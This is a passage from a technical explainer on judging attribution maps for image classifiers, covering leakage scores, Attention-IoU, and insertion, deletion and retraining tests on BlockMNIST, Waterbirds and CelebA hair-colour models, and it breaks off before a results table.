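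One of those other methods, occlusion, makes the result harder to interpret. It covers small patches of the picture and records how much the output changes. If covering part of the null block changes the output, the network responds to the block, though not strongly enough to change its answer. If reliance means any change in output, the network then relies slightly on a part of the picture that carries no information about the label. Some of the leakage may therefore come from the network and not from a fault in the maps.

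Leakage may be milder in CelebA because heads occupy roughly the same position in every photograph, much like a digit that is always on top. But hair length varies, so the area beside the neck shows hair in some pictures and clothing or background in others. A classifier that learned to detect blond hair there could produce attribution in that area for a short-haired man, even though it contains no hair.

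### A leakage measure that depends on scale

Yang and colleagues turned the size of the leak into a number. They computed IG for each BlockMNIST picture, kept only the attributions in the null block and took their L2 norm, the square root of the sum of their squares:

$$M_{\text{leakage}} = \mathbb{E}_x\, \sqrt{\sum_{i \in \text{null}} \mathrm{IG}_i(x)^2} .$$

A perfect score would be 0. They used it to compare ordinary training with several alternatives. Input-gradient regularisation penalises large gradients of a class's logit. PGD adversarial training trains the network on pictures altered in many small steps to fool it. Their own method penalises a gradient that combines the logits of all classes. The last row of the table is calculated from their first result.

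| Network | Leakage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 3.657 | 99.12% |
| Input-gradient regularisation | 3.461 | 94.56% |
| PGD adversarial training | 2.313 | 98.97% |
| Yang and colleagues' method | 2.259 | 93.05% |
| Standard training, all logits halved | 1.83 | 99.12% |

Halving every logit doesn't change which one is the largest, so the network's answer for each picture stays the same. But IG is linear, so every attribution is also halved, and the leakage falls from 3.657 to 1.83. That would be the best result in the table, even though the network uses the null block exactly as before.

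This matters because a penalty on gradients can shrink a network's outputs and attributions everywhere, including on the digit. The norms alone cannot show whether the lower figure for Yang and colleagues' method reflects less use of the null block, a smaller overall scale, or both. Scale may not be the whole explanation, since input-gradient regularisation also penalises gradients and lowered the figure by only 5%. Even if the lower figure entirely reflects less use of the null block, the method did only slightly better on this measure than adversarial training, which lost far less accuracy.

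The norm also depends on how concentrated the attribution is. Ten units of attribution spread evenly over 100 pixels have a norm of 1, while the same ten units on a single pixel have a norm of 10.

The share of absolute attribution that falls on the null block avoids both problems. It stays the same when the logits are halved, because the numerator and denominator both halve, and when the same attribution is spread over more pixels inside the block. The appendix by Shah and colleagues already contained a measure of leakage that does not depend on scale, although Yang and colleagues wrote that the literature had no quantitative measure. Shah and colleagues calculated the fraction of the highest-attribution pixels that lie in the null block. That fraction was much higher for standard networks than for adversarially trained ones, which supports the same conclusion as the gap between 3.657 and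 2.313.

A region's share doesn't show the absolute amount of attribution it received. If the null block gets 1 unit of attribution and the digit gets 3, the block's share is 25%. If the digit's attribution drops to 1, the block's share rises to 50%, even though its own attribution hasn't changed. Reporting the total absolute attribution next to the shares lets readers spot such cases, provided the logits are on a comparable scale.

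### Attention-IoU and the Waterbirds test

Unlike the region of BlockMNIST that carries no information, the background in Waterbirds can mislead a classifier, and the experimenter controls how much. Each image shows a bird cut out of a photograph and pasted onto a background of land or water. The classifier must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background is the spurious feature. At a training bias of 50%, the backgrounds are useless for the task, while at 100%, every waterbird is over water and every landbird is over land.

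Serianni and colleagues used Waterbirds to test a score they call Attention-IoU, and computed their maps with Grad-CAM instead of IG. Grad-CAM starts from a late layer's feature maps, which are coarse grids that each show where a learned pattern appears. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the output with respect to that grid, adds the weighted grids and keeps only the positive values. For the networks in this study, the result is a grid of about 7 by 7 cells over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, so a single cell could contain an eye, an eyebrow and part of the fringe. Sarridis and colleagues, who also used Grad-CAM, recommend enlarging the test pictures to get a finer grid.

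To compare two maps, or a map and a mask, Serianni and colleagues rescale each so that its values add up to 1. Calling the rescaled maps *P* and *Q*, the score is

$$\text{Attention-IoU}(P, Q) = \frac{\sum_i P_i Q_i}{\sum_i \left(\frac{P_i + Q_i}{2}\right)^2} .$$

The score is 1 when the two maps are identical and 0 when they do not overlap. Multiplying either original map by a constant does not change the score, so it avoids the scale problem in the leakage measure.

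However, this score is not the share of the map that falls on hair. Suppose a picture has four cells and hair fills two of them, so that the mask becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). A map that falls entirely on one hair cell, (1, 0, 0, 0), has a hair share of 100% and scores 0.8. A map spread evenly over the picture, (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), has a hair share of 50% and also scores 0.8. An even map scores 4/(3 + 1/*q*) against a mask that covers a fraction *q* of the picture, or 0.57 when hair covers 25%. A score of 0.6 against a hair mask is therefore weak evidence that the map is concentrated on the hair.

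On Waterbirds, Serianni and colleagues trained 20 networks at each level of bias and tested them on pictures whose backgrounds were unrelated to the birds. As the training bias rose from 50% to 100%, worst-group accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.21 and the score against the bird mask fell from 0.72 to 0.42, while scores against the background mask rose. Accuracy therefore dropped by 74% and the bird mask score by 42%, so the endpoints do not support their claim that the fall in the mask score almost exactly mirrors the proportional fall in accuracy. Both did fall as expected, and a second type of network gave a similar pattern.

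The result is good evidence that a map can show reliance on a background when the bird and the background occupy separate regions. It also shows that a mask score needs a reference point, because the score was only 0.72 even when birds and backgrounds were uncorrelated in training.

### Mask scores on CelebA

On CelebA, however, Serianni and colleagues found no strong correlation between an attribute's mask score and its worst-group accuracy. They trained networks on CelebAMask-HQ and scored 17 attributes against the matching masks, such as hair for Blond Hair and the mouth for Wearing Lipstick. Wearing Lipstick had a fairly low mask score but a moderately high worst-group accuracy. They suggest that the networks relied partly on other signs of gender, since the lipstick and Male labels nearly always go together.

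Two choices in the study may have weakened the relationship for hair colour. First, the study excluded any group with fewer than 1% of the test images. Blond men make up 0.9% of CelebA's own test set. At that rate, a test set of about 4,500 images would contain roughly 40 of them, just under the cut-off of 45. The accuracy figure may therefore have omitted blond men, the group on which hair-colour classifiers usually do worst. Second, the study excluded the masks for skin, clothing and background because those regions are so large, so attribution on a jaw or cheek was not scored separately.

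A mask score also has no reason to track failures that arise only because the training set has so few blond men.

### Comparing blond hair and wavy hair with the Male map

Serianni and colleagues also measured how much each attribute's map overlapped with the map for the Male label in the same photograph, then averaged the results across photographs. The Male map was strongest around the eyes, eyebrows and mouth. Average overlap with it ranged from 0.63 for black hair to 0.94 for lipstick, and tended to be higher for attributes whose predictions were more closely correlated with Male.

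Blond hair and wavy hair are useful to compare because both concern the hair and correlate similarly with Male in the networks' predictions (0.34 and 0.37 in absolute value). Their maps' overlaps with the Male map were 0.72 and 0.65. Most of the difference came from the area around the eyes, where the blond map was stronger.

If the blond classifier had learned to use gender from the correlation in its training data, weakening that correlation should reduce the overlap. Serianni and colleagues tested this by selecting training sets of equal size in which the correlation with Male ranged from −0.5 to −0.1. They summarised the results with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two quantities always rise together and about 0 when they have no tendency to do so.

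| Attribute | Overlap with Male map | Kendall's tau, training correlation and overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | 0.72 | 0.007 |
| Wavy hair | 0.65 | 0.785 |

A stronger correlation in the training data went with a larger overlap for wavy hair but made no difference for blond hair. Serianni and colleagues take the blond hair result as a sign of a hidden confounder, a property that CelebA doesn't label and that is connected with both blond hair and gender. They warn that methods which rebalance the groups may work poorly as a result. That warning seems to conflict with the large gain in worst-group accuracy that Sagawa and colleagues achieved with group DRO.

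The blond and Male maps could also overlap without a confounder. Both could highlight the area near the eyes, the blond map because eyebrow colour helps predict hair colour and the Male map because eyebrow shape helps predict gender. Hair at the temples and a fringe would also fall into the same coarse cells as the eyes and brows. The overlap would then be the same whatever the correlation in the training data, which matches the tau of 0.007. The wavy-hair map would overlap less with the Male map because eyebrows provide no information about waves. If this explanation is right, the overlap of 0.72 is not evidence that the blond output uses gender.

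Both explanations fit the scores. Changing only the colour of the eyebrows, and then only their shape, would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

### Co-located features

The eyebrow explanation depends on co-located features, which are different features that occupy the same pixels. Serianni and colleagues acknowledge that their score cannot distinguish such features, because a map shows where a network responds, but not whether it responds to colour, shape or texture. Their results include a clear case of this.

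The Eyeglasses map overlapped with the Male map by 0.86, far more than the maps for other attributes so weakly correlated with Male. The correlation was only 0.26, so it would be surprising if the network used gender to detect glasses or glasses to judge gender. To check, Serianni and colleagues trained separate networks to predict Male, some only on people with glasses and others only on people without. If the Male output had been using features of the glasses, its map should have stayed on the eyes when everyone wore them, but it moved to the mouth. They conclude that the original networks had used the eyes and brows to judge gender and the frames to detect glasses, and that the glasses had hidden the features useful for judging gender.

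The experiment worked because glasses can be present or absent while the eyes stay where they are. Hair colour and hair length are much harder to separate by selecting photographs. Every head of hair has both, and choosing only short-haired people to remove the effect of length would also remove most of the women from the training data.

Sarridis and colleagues planted hair colour as a shortcut by training a gender classifier on photographs in which gender and blond hair went together 99% of the time. Hair ranked only third among the 19 regions, with lips and eyebrows also near the top. They suggest that the eyebrows ranked high because they share the hair's colour, and the lips because women more often wear lipstick. They also point out that a network need not rely only on a planted shortcut. Hair's rank could therefore mean that the map understated the network's reliance on hair or that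 the network also used other cues.

For a gender classifier trained on ordinary CelebA photographs, lips ranked first and hair eighteenth by attribution per pixel. Hair could still have had a substantial share of the total, since it covers many pixels. If a hair-colour classifier judges gender by similar cues, its map might show more attribution on the mouth.

Sarridis and colleagues also display the small square patches with the highest attribution, to help show what a network responds to within a region. Twenty patches of blond hair from a gender classifier suggest that colour matters, but they would not show whether length does, since a small patch rarely reveals how long the hair is.

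### When region shares and perturbation disagree

A region can also hold most of the attribution but have little influence on the answer. Schaaf, de Mitri and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs after pasting a ball into every cat picture. The networks learned to use the ball. One, an EfficientNet, classified 99% of such pictures correctly, but only 74% of pictures without balls.

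The region shares reflected this. The share on the cat was 0.2 to 0.5, depending on the network and the attribution method, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 for networks trained without balls. The share on the ball was 0.3 to 0.8, compared with 0.1 or less. In dog pictures, most of the attribution still fell on the dog, and the maps looked sensible.

Schaaf and colleagues then replaced the highest-ranked parts of each picture with random noise, one 9-by-9 patch at a time, and recorded the average fall in the prediction. With IG maps for the EfficientNet, the fall was 0.72 for cats but 0.00 for dogs. Replacing patches in random order produced a fall of 0.04.

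A network that has learned "cat if there is a ball, otherwise dog" would behave like this. It predicts "dog" whenever there is no ball, so covering the dog changes nothing. The maps may still have looked convincing because shares don't reflect the size of the attributions. The network could also predict "dog" for the black baseline, and the IG attributions would then be small or cancel out. If the dog gets 0.04 and the background 0.01, the dog's share is 80%, the same as if they had received 4 and 1.

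If a hair-colour classifier outputs "dark" by default, a large share of the attribution on a dark-haired man's hair or face would mean little. Comparing the classifier's output for his image with its output for the baseline, and reporting the total attribution, would reveal the problem.

The perturbation test also failed in another experiment, in which Schaaf and colleagues trained networks on pictures of fruit where apples always appeared in front of apple trees. In the EfficientNet, the share of attribution on the apple fell by about 50 percentage points, correctly indicating that the network relied on the background. But replacing the highest-ranked patches lowered the prediction for apples by only 0.01 to 0.07, less than the 0.13 for patches chosen at random. The tree filled so much of the picture that the network could still use what remained after small pieces were destroyed. A gender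 cue that appears in the lips, brows, jaw and hair could similarly survive the loss of any one region. Schaaf and colleagues recommend combining several measures instead of relying on one, or on visual inspection.

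## Running the insertion game

A map can cover the hair neatly and still misrepresent the model, so it needs checking against the model's own outputs. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) designed the insertion game in *RISE* to do this, specifically to rank explanation methods on one fixed model. Researchers had often scored a map by how well it matched a human-drawn outline of the object. Petsiuk and colleagues objected that a model may recognise a car partly by the road. A map that correctly highlights the road would score lower for missing the car. The insertion game uses only the model's outputs, so nobody has to judge where the important pixels ought to be.

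An attribution map that correctly shows a hair-colour classifier using lipstick can score well in the insertion game, so a good score doesn't mean that the classifier should be using the highlighted pixels.

### The procedure

The game needs a model, a photograph, an attribution map and a number *N* of pixels to insert at each step. It runs as follows:

1. Blur the photograph heavily to make the canvas, run the model on it and record the probability of the chosen class.
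2. Copy the *N* highest-ranked missing pixels from the photograph onto the canvas.
3. Run the model on the result and record the probability again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the canvas has become the photograph.
5. Plot the probabilities against the fraction of pixels inserted and calculate the area under the curve.

If the game takes *K* steps and the recorded values are *h*₀, *h*₁, …, *h_K*, the trapezoid rule gives

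$$\text{insertion score} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{h_{k-1}+h_k}{2}.$$

The deletion game starts from the full photograph and sets the highest-ranked pixels to zero first, so with a faithful map, the probability should fall quickly and the area under its curve should be small. The published pseudocode for insertion records the output for the photograph as its first value, but this should presumably be the output for the starting canvas, so the code may need correcting before it is reused.

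Petsiuk and colleagues used the game to test their own method, also called RISE. It runs the model on thousands of randomly masked copies of a picture and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the probability high. They compared it with Grad-CAM, with a sliding window that covers one square at a time, and with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for partly hidden pictures. These were the scores for a ResNet-50 on the ImageNet validation images:

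| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.7267 | 0.1076 |
| LIME | 0.6940 | 0.1217 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.6766 | 0.1232 |
| Sliding window | 0.6618 | 0.1421 |

RISE may have had an advantage in the insertion game because it builds its map from the model's outputs on partly hidden images, and the game scores maps using similar outputs. The figures are now mainly of historical interest because later studies used a different canvas and different images.

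### One model, two maps

Suppose a portrait has four equal regions: hair, face, clothing and background. The model gives "blond" a probability of 0.1 until the hair is inserted and 0.9 afterwards, whichever other regions are present.

One map ranks the hair first, so the recorded probabilities are 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. The first step contributes a quarter of the average of 0.1 and 0.9, which is 0.125, and each of the other three contributes 0.225, so the insertion score is 0.8. A second map ranks the hair last, so the probabilities are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, and the score is 0.2.

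Both games use the same model, which relies entirely on hair. The second map scores badly because it shows the hair in the wrong place.

### Choosing the canvas

Petsiuk and colleagues chose a blurred canvas because pixels inserted on a flat one can form shapes that look like objects. If the first pixels happen to form an oval, for example, a model may classify it as a balloon. Blurring removes fine detail without creating sharp edges. They add that blurring raised every method's score, but this is a weaker argument because higher scores for all methods don't make the ranking more accurate. For deletion they used a flat colour, because a good model can infer the content of a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

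Blurring can leave a blond patch on top of the head, which is a drawback for a hair-colour canvas, as it is for a baseline. With the earlier scores of 2.5 for the blurred copy and 3 for the photograph, the probability of "blond" starts at 0.92 and ends at 0.95. Any insertion order that keeps the curve within that range also scores within it, so the game can barely separate good maps from bad ones. Running the model on the canvas before the game reveals the problem, and a heavier blur or a flat colour may solve it.

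A flat canvas also has drawbacks. The model may label a black canvas "dark" with near certainty, which leaves the curve little room to rise when the person has dark hair. Pasting hair onto a flat colour gives it a sharp outline that shows its length, which is a cue to gender.

Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, compared three fillers: the dataset's average colour, random noise and blur. The average colour fails to hide pixels that are already close to it, noise adds artificial fine detail, and blur may leave information behind. On ImageNet, insertion scores with the average colour and with blur agreed closely (rank correlation 0.89), but scores with noise agreed less with either (0.54 and 0.60).

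The canvas also affects the size of the scores. In *Making Sense of Dependence*, Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022) used a black canvas with a ResNet-50 and obtained 0.554 for RISE and 0.386 for IG. Petsiuk and colleagues had reported 0.7267 for RISE with a blurred canvas. The studies used different sets of images, so the canvas may not explain the whole gap. Still, a score means little unless the investigator also reports the canvas.

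Another option is to use the integrated gradients baseline as the canvas. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) argue that choosing the canvas separately can bias the evaluation, because an attribution has meaning only relative to its baseline. If the canvas matches the baseline and the game records the same output that the map explains, the attributions add up to the total rise of the curve. But the game then can't reveal features that the map misses because they resemble the baseline. For example, black hair gets almost no attribution from a black baseline, and inserting it into a black canvas hardly changes the picture. Repeating the game on a canvas of a different colour would help expose the error.

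### Pixels, patches and step size

Inserting single pixels follows the map's ranking exactly. But IG maps are grainy, so the highest-ranked pixels are often scattered, and the first pictures may look like coloured specks on the canvas. Inserting whole patches keeps small pieces of hair or lip intact.

Gevaert and colleagues tested IROF, a patch-based form of deletion that divides the picture into about 100 segments of similar pixels and ranks them by average attribution. They point out that a map highlighting a few highly influential pixels may do well in the pixel version and poorly in this one, while a map highlighting the right regions may do the reverse. Opposing attributions within a patch can also offset each other. If a patch at the hairline contains hair with an attribution of +4 and a gender cue with −5, its total is −1, so the hair is inserted late along with the gender cue.

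The coarseness of the map also affects the score. Novello and colleagues varied the grid that their method, HSIC, uses to compute maps for the MobileNetV2 network. Going from a 6-by-6 to a 10-by-10 grid lowered the insertion score from 0.402 to 0.340, which is worse, and lowered the deletion score from 0.097 to 0.090, which is better. They suggest that a spread-out map helps insertion because it adds useful secondary detail early, whereas a sharp map helps deletion because it removes the key regions quickly. An IG map and a smooth Grad-CAM map therefore differ in coarseness as well as faithfulness, and both can affect their scores.

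The step size matters less, provided it is small. A 224 by 224 picture has 50,176 pixels, so inserting 224 at a time takes 224 steps and 225 runs of the model. With only four steps, as in the example above, the trapezoid rule treats the probability as rising evenly while the hair is inserted. Small steps would give a score close to 0.9 instead of 0.8 if the probability actually jumped at the first few hair pixels, and 0.7 if it jumped only when the hair was complete.

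How the area is calculated matters even less. The plain average of the five recorded values is 0.74 for one map and 0.26 for the other, instead of 0.8 and 0.2. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) shows that the two methods always rank insertion orders the same way.

### Which output to record, and on what scale

Petsiuk and colleagues recorded the probability, which is easy to interpret and always lies between 0 and 1. Gevaert and colleagues recorded the logit, which keeps rising after the probability has flattened. With two classes, the difference between the logits is safer than either logit alone, both here and for attribution maps.

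Hama and colleagues prove that the choice of scale doesn't affect which insertion order is best if the logit difference is a sum of separate contributions. The scale can still change how imperfect maps rank. Suppose the logit difference starts at −4, and hair adds 5, the face adds 3, clothing adds 2 and the background adds nothing.

| Order of insertion | Logit difference at each stage | Score on logit difference | Score on probability |
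|---|---|---|---|
| Hair, face, clothing, background | −4, 1, 4, 6, 6 | 3.0 | 0.80 |
| Face, hair, clothing, background | −4, −1, 4, 6, 6 | 2.5 | 0.69 |
| Hair, background, clothing, face | −4, 1, 1, 3, 6 | 1.5 | 0.73 |

The first order scores best on both scales, but the other two swap places. On the probability scale, the score depends mostly on how early the logit difference crosses zero, since the model's answer changes there. The score on the logit-difference scale also depends on how well the map ranks the remaining contributions. Probability is therefore better for finding which pixels produce the answer "blond", and the logit difference is better for judging the whole ranking.

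A raw score also depends on where the curve starts and ends. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* divides each output by the output for the full photograph. Hama and colleagues subtract the area under the straight line joining the curve's first and last points. One can also rescale the curve so that the canvas counts as 0 and the photograph as 1, which changes the score in the four-region example from 0.8 to 0.875.

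None of these affects the ranking of two maps for a single photograph with a positive output, but they can change how two methods rank when scores are averaged over several photographs. Suppose the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.9 in one portrait and from 0.1 to 0.3 in another. One method scores 0.74 and 0.14 on them, while a second scores 0.66 and 0.20. The first method has the higher raw average, 0.44 against 0.43. After rescaling, its average is 0.5 and the second method's is 0.6, because the portrait with the smaller rise now counts as much as the other. Rescaling is unreliable when the first and last probabilities are close, as with the blurred canvas that starts at 0.92 and ends at 0.95. Reporting the raw curve with its first and last values lets readers apply whichever version they prefer.

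Finally, the game has to record the probability of the class that the map explains. For ImageNet, Petsiuk and colleagues used the class with the highest probability. For a blond man whom the classifier misclassifies, that class is "dark". In the earlier classifier *z* = 4*h* − 5*m* − 1, a map for "dark" ranks the gender pixels first and the hair last, and a map for "blond" reverses that order. Both maps are legitimate, but recording the wrong class turns a good score into a bad one. In the four-region example, the map that ranks hair first would score 0.2 if the game recorded "dark" instead of "blond".

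With more than two classes, the probability of the chosen class can stay steady while another class overtakes it. Gevaert and colleagues therefore also count the smallest number of inserted pixels that produces the original answer. For a two-class hair-colour classifier, this number is the pixel count at which the curve first crosses 0.5 toward the original answer.

### Insertion and deletion

Inserting the most relevant 25% of pixels into a canvas produces the same picture as removing the other 75% from the photograph and filling the gaps with that canvas. Gevaert and colleagues use this to show that inserting the most relevant pixels first gives the same score as deleting the least relevant first, as long as both games run through every pixel. Likewise, a map's ordinary deletion score equals the insertion score of the same map with its pixel ranking reversed.

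In the four-region example, removing the hair first gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and a deletion score of 0.2. The map that ranks hair last has the same insertion score. This equality requires both games to use the same canvas, so it doesn't hold exactly for the original versions, which use a blurred canvas for insertion and a black one for deletion. It also fails if a game stops early. Gevaert and colleagues stopped their deletion tests at 15% of the pixels to avoid pictures too unlike the originals.

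Ordinary insertion tests whether a feature is sufficient for the output, while ordinary deletion tests whether it is necessary. Suppose the probability rises to 0.9 once either the hair or the eyebrows are visible, because both reveal the hair's colour. Inserting the hair first raises the probability immediately, so the hair is sufficient. Removing the hair first leaves the probability at 0.9, so the hair isn't necessary. A correct map can therefore score much better in one game than in the other.

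Novello and colleagues prefer deletion. The first few steps determine most of the score in either game, and in deletion those steps use images still close to the real photograph, while in insertion they use images close to an arbitrary canvas. This is a good reason to trust the early part of a deletion curve more, but deletion alone could miss a cue present in several parts of the face.

The insertion and deletion games can rank attribution methods in opposite orders. In Novello and colleagues' ResNet-50 results, LIME beat IG at insertion (0.472 to 0.386), but IG beat LIME at deletion, where lower is better (0.138 to 0.186).

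### The score of a random order

A score of 0.6 sounds better than chance, but chance isn't always 0.5. In the example where only hair matters, a random order is equally likely to insert the hair first, second, third or last. The four scores are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and their average is 0.5. The average changes if two regions interact, even though the curve still runs from 0.1 to 0.9:

| The probability rises to 0.9 when the picture contains | Best order | Average random order | Worst order |
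|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| Both hair and face | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.2 |
| Either hair or face | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.4 |

A score of 0.6 is the best possible result in the second row and worse than random in the third.

Hama and colleagues derived the general rule. They split the output into the value for the canvas, the separate effect of each feature, and the extra joint effect of every group of features. Write Δ_u for the joint effect of a group *u* containing |*u*| features. It appears in the curve only after the last member of the group has gone in. In a random order of *n* features, the average position of that last member is |*u*|(*n* + 1)/(|*u*| + 1). A single feature therefore arrives halfway through on average, the later of two arrives two-thirds of the way through, and the last of three arrives three-quarters of the way through. The average height of the curve is

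$$\mathbb{E}[\text{height}] = \sum_{u}\frac{\Delta_u}{|u|+1},$$

where the empty group stands for the canvas. If the features have only separate effects, the result is halfway between the first value and the last. Positive joint effects push it below halfway, and overlapping cues push it above. For the row that needs both hair and face, the formula gives 0.1 + 0.8/3 = 0.37. The table has 0.33 because the trapezoid rule gives the two end points half weight, and the gap disappears as the number of steps grows.

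In practice nobody knows all the joint effects in an image network, so the investigator has to measure the reference score by playing the game with several random orders. This score can be far from 0.5. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* reports that on 50,000 ImageNet images, random orders scored 0.227 on a VGG-16 network and 0.355 on a ResNet-34, as fractions of the original output. IG scored 0.425 and 0.489. IG scored higher on the ResNet-34 but beat the random order by less there (0.134 against 0.198), which is one reason to be cautious when comparing different models.

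The reference should use the same patches, steps and canvas as the game. Even then it may be too easy to beat, because a smooth map inserts connected pieces of a face while a random order of pixels inserts specks. Gevaert and colleagues suggest an edge detector as an alternative reference. For aligned portraits, a map from another person's portrait would be a stricter test, since it would also tend to cover the head. If it scored as well as the person's own map, the score would reflect only that faces are usually in the middle of the picture.

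A map can beat the reference without being the most faithful one available. Hama and colleagues give an example with three features, which could stand for hair, eyebrows and lips, with separate effects of 3, 2 and 1. Hair and eyebrows overlap, so inserting both adds 1.5 less to the output than the sum of their separate effects. Dividing this overlap equally, as IG does here, gives attributions of 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Inserting the features in that order produces outputs of 0, 3, 3.5 and 4.5. Inserting the lips before the eyebrows produces 0, 3, 4 and 4.5, which has a larger area. The score is highest for the order that builds up the output most efficiently, which can differ from the order given by a fair division of credit.

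### Pictures unlike the training data

The main objection to both games is that models never see half-filled pictures during training, so a change in the output may be caused by the strangeness of the picture rather than by the pixels just added or removed. A hair-colour classifier shown a few blond specks on a grey background might output "dark" only because it has no sensible output for such a picture. Cai and colleagues also cite Wang and Wang (2024), who searched directly for pixel orders that change the prediction as much as possible, and found orders that did so without reflecting how the model normally works.

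Hooker and colleagues (2019) responded with ROAR, short for remove and retrain. The investigator computes an attribution map for every training and test picture, removes the highest-ranked pixels, trains a new network on the altered pictures and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on altered pictures, a large fall in accuracy should mean that the missing pixels were informative. Many popular attribution methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

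Cai and colleagues attribute much of that result to negative attributions. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest signed scores first, so it leaves strongly negative ones, which can carry a lot of information. In the attribution map for "blond" on a photo of a blond man, for example, the gender cues might be strongly negative, and a new network could still learn from them after ROAR removed his hair. Removing pixels in order of absolute attribution avoids this problem.

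For a hair-colour classifier, accuracy would also have little room to fall, from about 95% to the 85% that comes from labelling everyone "dark".

Gevaert and colleagues make the more basic objection that ROAR tests a retrained network instead of the one under investigation. The retrained network can learn to use parts of the picture that the original ignored, and may even infer the class from the shape of the removed area. ROAR therefore measures which pixels are informative in the dataset more than which ones a particular model uses, so it doesn't directly test whether an existing classifier relies on gender.

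Cai and colleagues propose versions that change the network less. One keeps the highest-ranked pixels instead of removing them, then retrains only the final layer. With 10% of the data and 10% of the usual training passes, it ran about 100 times faster than full retraining. They also tested the reverse, removing pixels by absolute attribution, and measured the area between the two accuracy curves. On ImageNet, the area for IG was 21.5 with a ResNet-50 but only 3.3 with Swin-T, a transformer, where IG's curves almost matched those for a random order.

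The evidence for the new tests is partly circular. Some of it is that, on the smaller datasets, the tests rank IG above two simpler gradient methods, as IG's theory predicts. But one purpose of such a test should be to check whether that theory holds for real networks. Retraining the final layer is also awkward when testing whether a classifier relies on gender, because that depends partly on the weight this layer gives to any unit that separates men from women, and retraining could change that weight.

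Another response is to fill the gaps more naturally. Rong and colleagues (2022) looked for better replacement values for the removed pixels with their method, ROAD. Cai and colleagues object that a filler unrelated to the map's baseline can introduce its own bias. In a portrait, a filler that reconstructs missing hair from the surrounding pixels may also restore the hair's colour, and the game would then treat the colour as removed when it is still visible.

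*Local Path Integration for Attribution* leaves the model alone and subtracts one game from the other. Its measure, DiffID, compares a picture that contains only the highest-ranked pixels with one that contains the same number of the lowest-ranked pixels. The difference in output is large if the ranking is good. Both pictures are equally incomplete, so some of the effect of their strangeness should cancel. (The printed definition removes the lowest-ranked pixels in the deletion game, which would make the two pictures identical. It presumably means the highest-ranked ones.)

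Another advantage of DiffID follows from a result by Hama and colleagues. For a random order, the average difference between the two games is zero, whatever joint effects the model contains, provided both games use the same filler. The published random scores are consistent with this, at 0.227 in both games on VGG-16 and 0.355 and 0.356 on ResNet-34. An investigator can therefore interpret the sign of the difference without first estimating a reference, though the spread of random results still matters.

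The cancellation is only partial, as the paper acknowledges. An image showing a connected block of hair and one showing scattered background specks can be equally incomplete, yet one can be less like the training images than the other. Subtraction can also hide a disagreement between the games. On the ResNet-34, IG beat the random order at insertion but did worse at deletion, scoring 0.425 against random's 0.356. The 0.425 is identical to IG's insertion score on VGG-16, so it could be a copying error, but only someone who saw both scores would notice.

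### How far the tests agree

Gevaert and colleagues report that Tomsett and colleagues (2020) found that these tests ranked maps differently, although they should rank them similarly if they all measure faithfulness. Scores depended heavily on how the tester hid the pixels and on whether the most or least relevant ones were hidden first.

Gevaert and colleagues extended the comparison to 14 attribution methods and eight image datasets, using 256 correctly classified images from each. Correlations between different kinds of test were mostly low. Changing the filler within one kind of test usually mattered less, except for insertion with noise. They conclude that the tests probably measure different properties of a map. Random variation in each test could also explain part of the low agreement, since noise tends to lower correlations.

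They measured how consistently each test ranked the 14 methods from one picture to the next, and insertion was among the least consistent on nearly all the datasets. The method that ranks first on one portrait may easily rank lower on the next, even with the same model and settings.

They therefore recommend scoring many pictures and comparing methods picture by picture with a paired statistical test. They also report how often one method beats the other, because an average can hide this. If one method scored 0.30 higher on 40 portraits and 0.05 lower on the other 60, its average score would be 0.09 higher even though it scored lower on most portraits.

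## Reading an insertion score as evidence about the model

Petsiuk and colleagues designed the insertion game to compare attribution methods on one fixed model, but Yang and colleagues used it to compare models. They trained hair-colour classifiers in several ways, computed an integrated-gradients (IG) map for each and played the game with that map. They took a higher insertion score as a sign that a classifier used hair more and gender less. But because both the model and the map change between classifiers, a difference in scores can come from either.

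### A penalty on steep outputs

Yang and colleagues wanted to discourage reliance on spurious features without having to name them. They call a feature robust if it contributes about equally to the output from one image to the next, and non-robust if its contribution fluctuates. They expect fluctuating features to make the output change steeply as pixels change, so they add a penalty on steepness to the ordinary training loss:

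$$\lambda\,\Big\lVert \nabla_x \log \sum_i e^{f_i(x)} \Big\rVert_2 .$$

Here *f_i*(*x*) is the logit for class *i*, ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the pixels, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Yang and colleagues interpret the sum as a density, meaning how probable the model makes the picture whatever its class, up to a constant factor. With a blond logit *b* and a dark logit *d*, the penalised gradient is

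$$p_b \nabla b + p_d \nabla d,$$

the average of the two logits' gradients, weighted by the two probabilities. Input-gradient regularisation, an older method, penalises only the gradient of the labelled class's logit. Yang and colleagues argue that this lets a feature keep acting inconsistently through the other class.

The penalty does not single out gender. In the invented classifier *z* = 4*h* − 5*m* − 1, where *h* is 1 for blond hair and *m* is 1 for a man, being a man always lowers the score by 5, just as consistently as blond hair raises it by 4.

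The penalty can also fall to zero without changing any predictions. Subtracting log(*e^b* + *e^d*) from both logits leaves the probabilities the same, because both logits move by the same amount, but the two exponentials now add up to 1 for every picture. The logarithm of their sum is then constant, so its gradient is zero. A classifier that relied entirely on gender could therefore have a penalty of zero. Training may never find that solution, so only experiments can show whether the penalty reduces reliance on gender in practice.

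### The accuracy results

Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-34 networks for 50 passes through the data on CelebA and 300 on Waterbirds. In the Waterbirds training data, 95% of the waterbirds were over water. The penalties they compared include score matching, which is meant to bring the density implied by the logits closer to that of real images. All results are percentages.

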